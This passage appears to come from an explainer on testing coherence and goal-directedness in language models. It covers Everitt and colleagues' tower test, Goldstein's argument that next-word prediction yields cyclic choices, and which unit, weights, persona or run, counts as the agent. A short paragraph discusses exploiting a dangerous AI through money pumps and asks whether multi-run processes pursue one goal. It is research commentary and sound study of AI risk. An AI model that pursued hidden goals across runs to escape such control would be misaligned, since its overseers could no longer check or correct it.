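| cherry, apple | apple | apple | apple | cherry |
| Cycle? | No | Yes | No | No |

The first program is wrong about two of the pairs, but always in the same way, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. If it would pay for each swap, a trader could still take money from it repeatedly. The second program never has cyclic preferences during a run. If a right choice scores 1 and a wrong one 0, its average score on each pair is 0.5, which gives a bias² of 0.25, a variance of 0.25 and an error-incoherence of 50%.

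A forced-choice test that combined many runs would classify the second program differently again. The program would choose each fruit in a pair 50% of the time, so the test would classify it as indifferent between all three fruits, even though it isn't indifferent between any two of them within a single run.

### Using abilities for a given goal

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, presents a test that fixes the goal in advance. It defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities towards a given goal. Suppose a model measures blocks accurately when measuring is the whole task, but guesses their heights when it has to build a tower. If its separate skills would allow a tower of 80 centimetres and it builds one of 60, the 20-centimetre shortfall counts against its goal-directedness rather than its ability.

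Across four main tasks, most of the models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. Unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness, this measure does not count a lack of skill as a lack of purpose. Because the goal is fixed, an observer also can't invent one to fit the behaviour. But a low score doesn't distinguish a model with no goal from one pursuing a different goal, such as finishing quickly.

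*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also tries to separate skill from purpose in its experiments. The agent coped well when the researchers transformed its environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first, but irrelevant features that looked like goals could distract it. An agent can therefore be reliable under some changes and not others, which a single score would not show.

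### Predicting words and choosing actions

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models produce text prevents them from being fully coherent. A model outputs the words that are likely to come next, which is a different task from choosing what would be best. Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 when asked about B, and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". These probabilities are coherent. But if the model always gives the likelier answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". If it samples its answers at random in separate conversations, it will give these contradictory answers about 29% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8).

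Goldstein extends the argument to the probabilities a model states and to its choices between actions. The stated probabilities would expose the model to a Dutch book, and the choices would form cycles. A cycle could arise, for example, if the text so far leaves three rankings equally likely: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two of the three rankings put A over B, two put B over C, and two put C over A, so a model that gives the more likely answer to each comparison will choose in a cycle.

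The word "never" depends on Goldstein's assumptions, including that the probabilities of different sentences reflect their meanings, as they do in the example, and that an ideally rational model remains uncertain about claims about preferences. If one ranking in the example had a probability above one half, every answer would follow it and the cycle would disappear. A network trained to imitate a perfect maximiser could in principle put nearly all its probability on the maximiser's choices while still predicting words. The argument is more convincing for a model that predicts what people in general might write than for one whose training has rewarded particular results.

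The measurements, including those in Wang and colleagues' study, which Goldstein helped to supervise, also suggest that cycles are rare in practice. A rare cycle can still cost an agent money if a trader finds it. Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI. But the trader would need to keep dealing with the same agent, and it is unclear what "the same agent" means for a language model.

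### The weights, the persona and the run

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one conversation to the next, but they can produce several characters, each with its own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician and fitted its utilities again, repeating this for different politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump.

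A better candidate is the persona, the character that the model adopts by default after assistant training. Most of the preference tests measure this persona under one kind of prompt. Further training can change the persona. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%.

The agent could also be a single run, meaning one conversation or task from beginning to end. Goldstein distinguishes the "agent of the model" from the "agent of the context", and accepts that the argument about exploitation may not apply to the second. Within a conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them. It could also follow Thornley's rule, which requires remembering rejected options. A separate run has no memory of them unless someone supplies a record.

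A system can be incoherent even if each of its runs is coherent. Suppose a company runs two copies of the program that picks a ranking when it starts, and both spend from the company's account. One copy ranks apples above bananas and pays a cent to trade a banana for an apple. The other ranks bananas above apples and pays a cent to trade the apple back for a banana. Each copy has followed a consistent ranking, but the company has its banana back and two cents less.

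The choice of agent also affects what a test can find. If an experimenter restarts the model for each question, no single run makes all the choices, so the results describe the weights and the prompt. Asking every question in one run tests one continuous agent, but each answer becomes part of the history that precedes the next, which again raises the problem of when two outcomes count as the same.

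Some participants in online debates about AI risk would look for coherence in the whole process that completes a task, which might include several runs, written notes and software tools. They argue that the steps of a long and complicated task must all serve one goal, whatever the same model would do in other conversations. Testing this would require following such a process for a long time. Wang and colleagues gave models tools and let them do as they liked, but stopped each session after ten turns.
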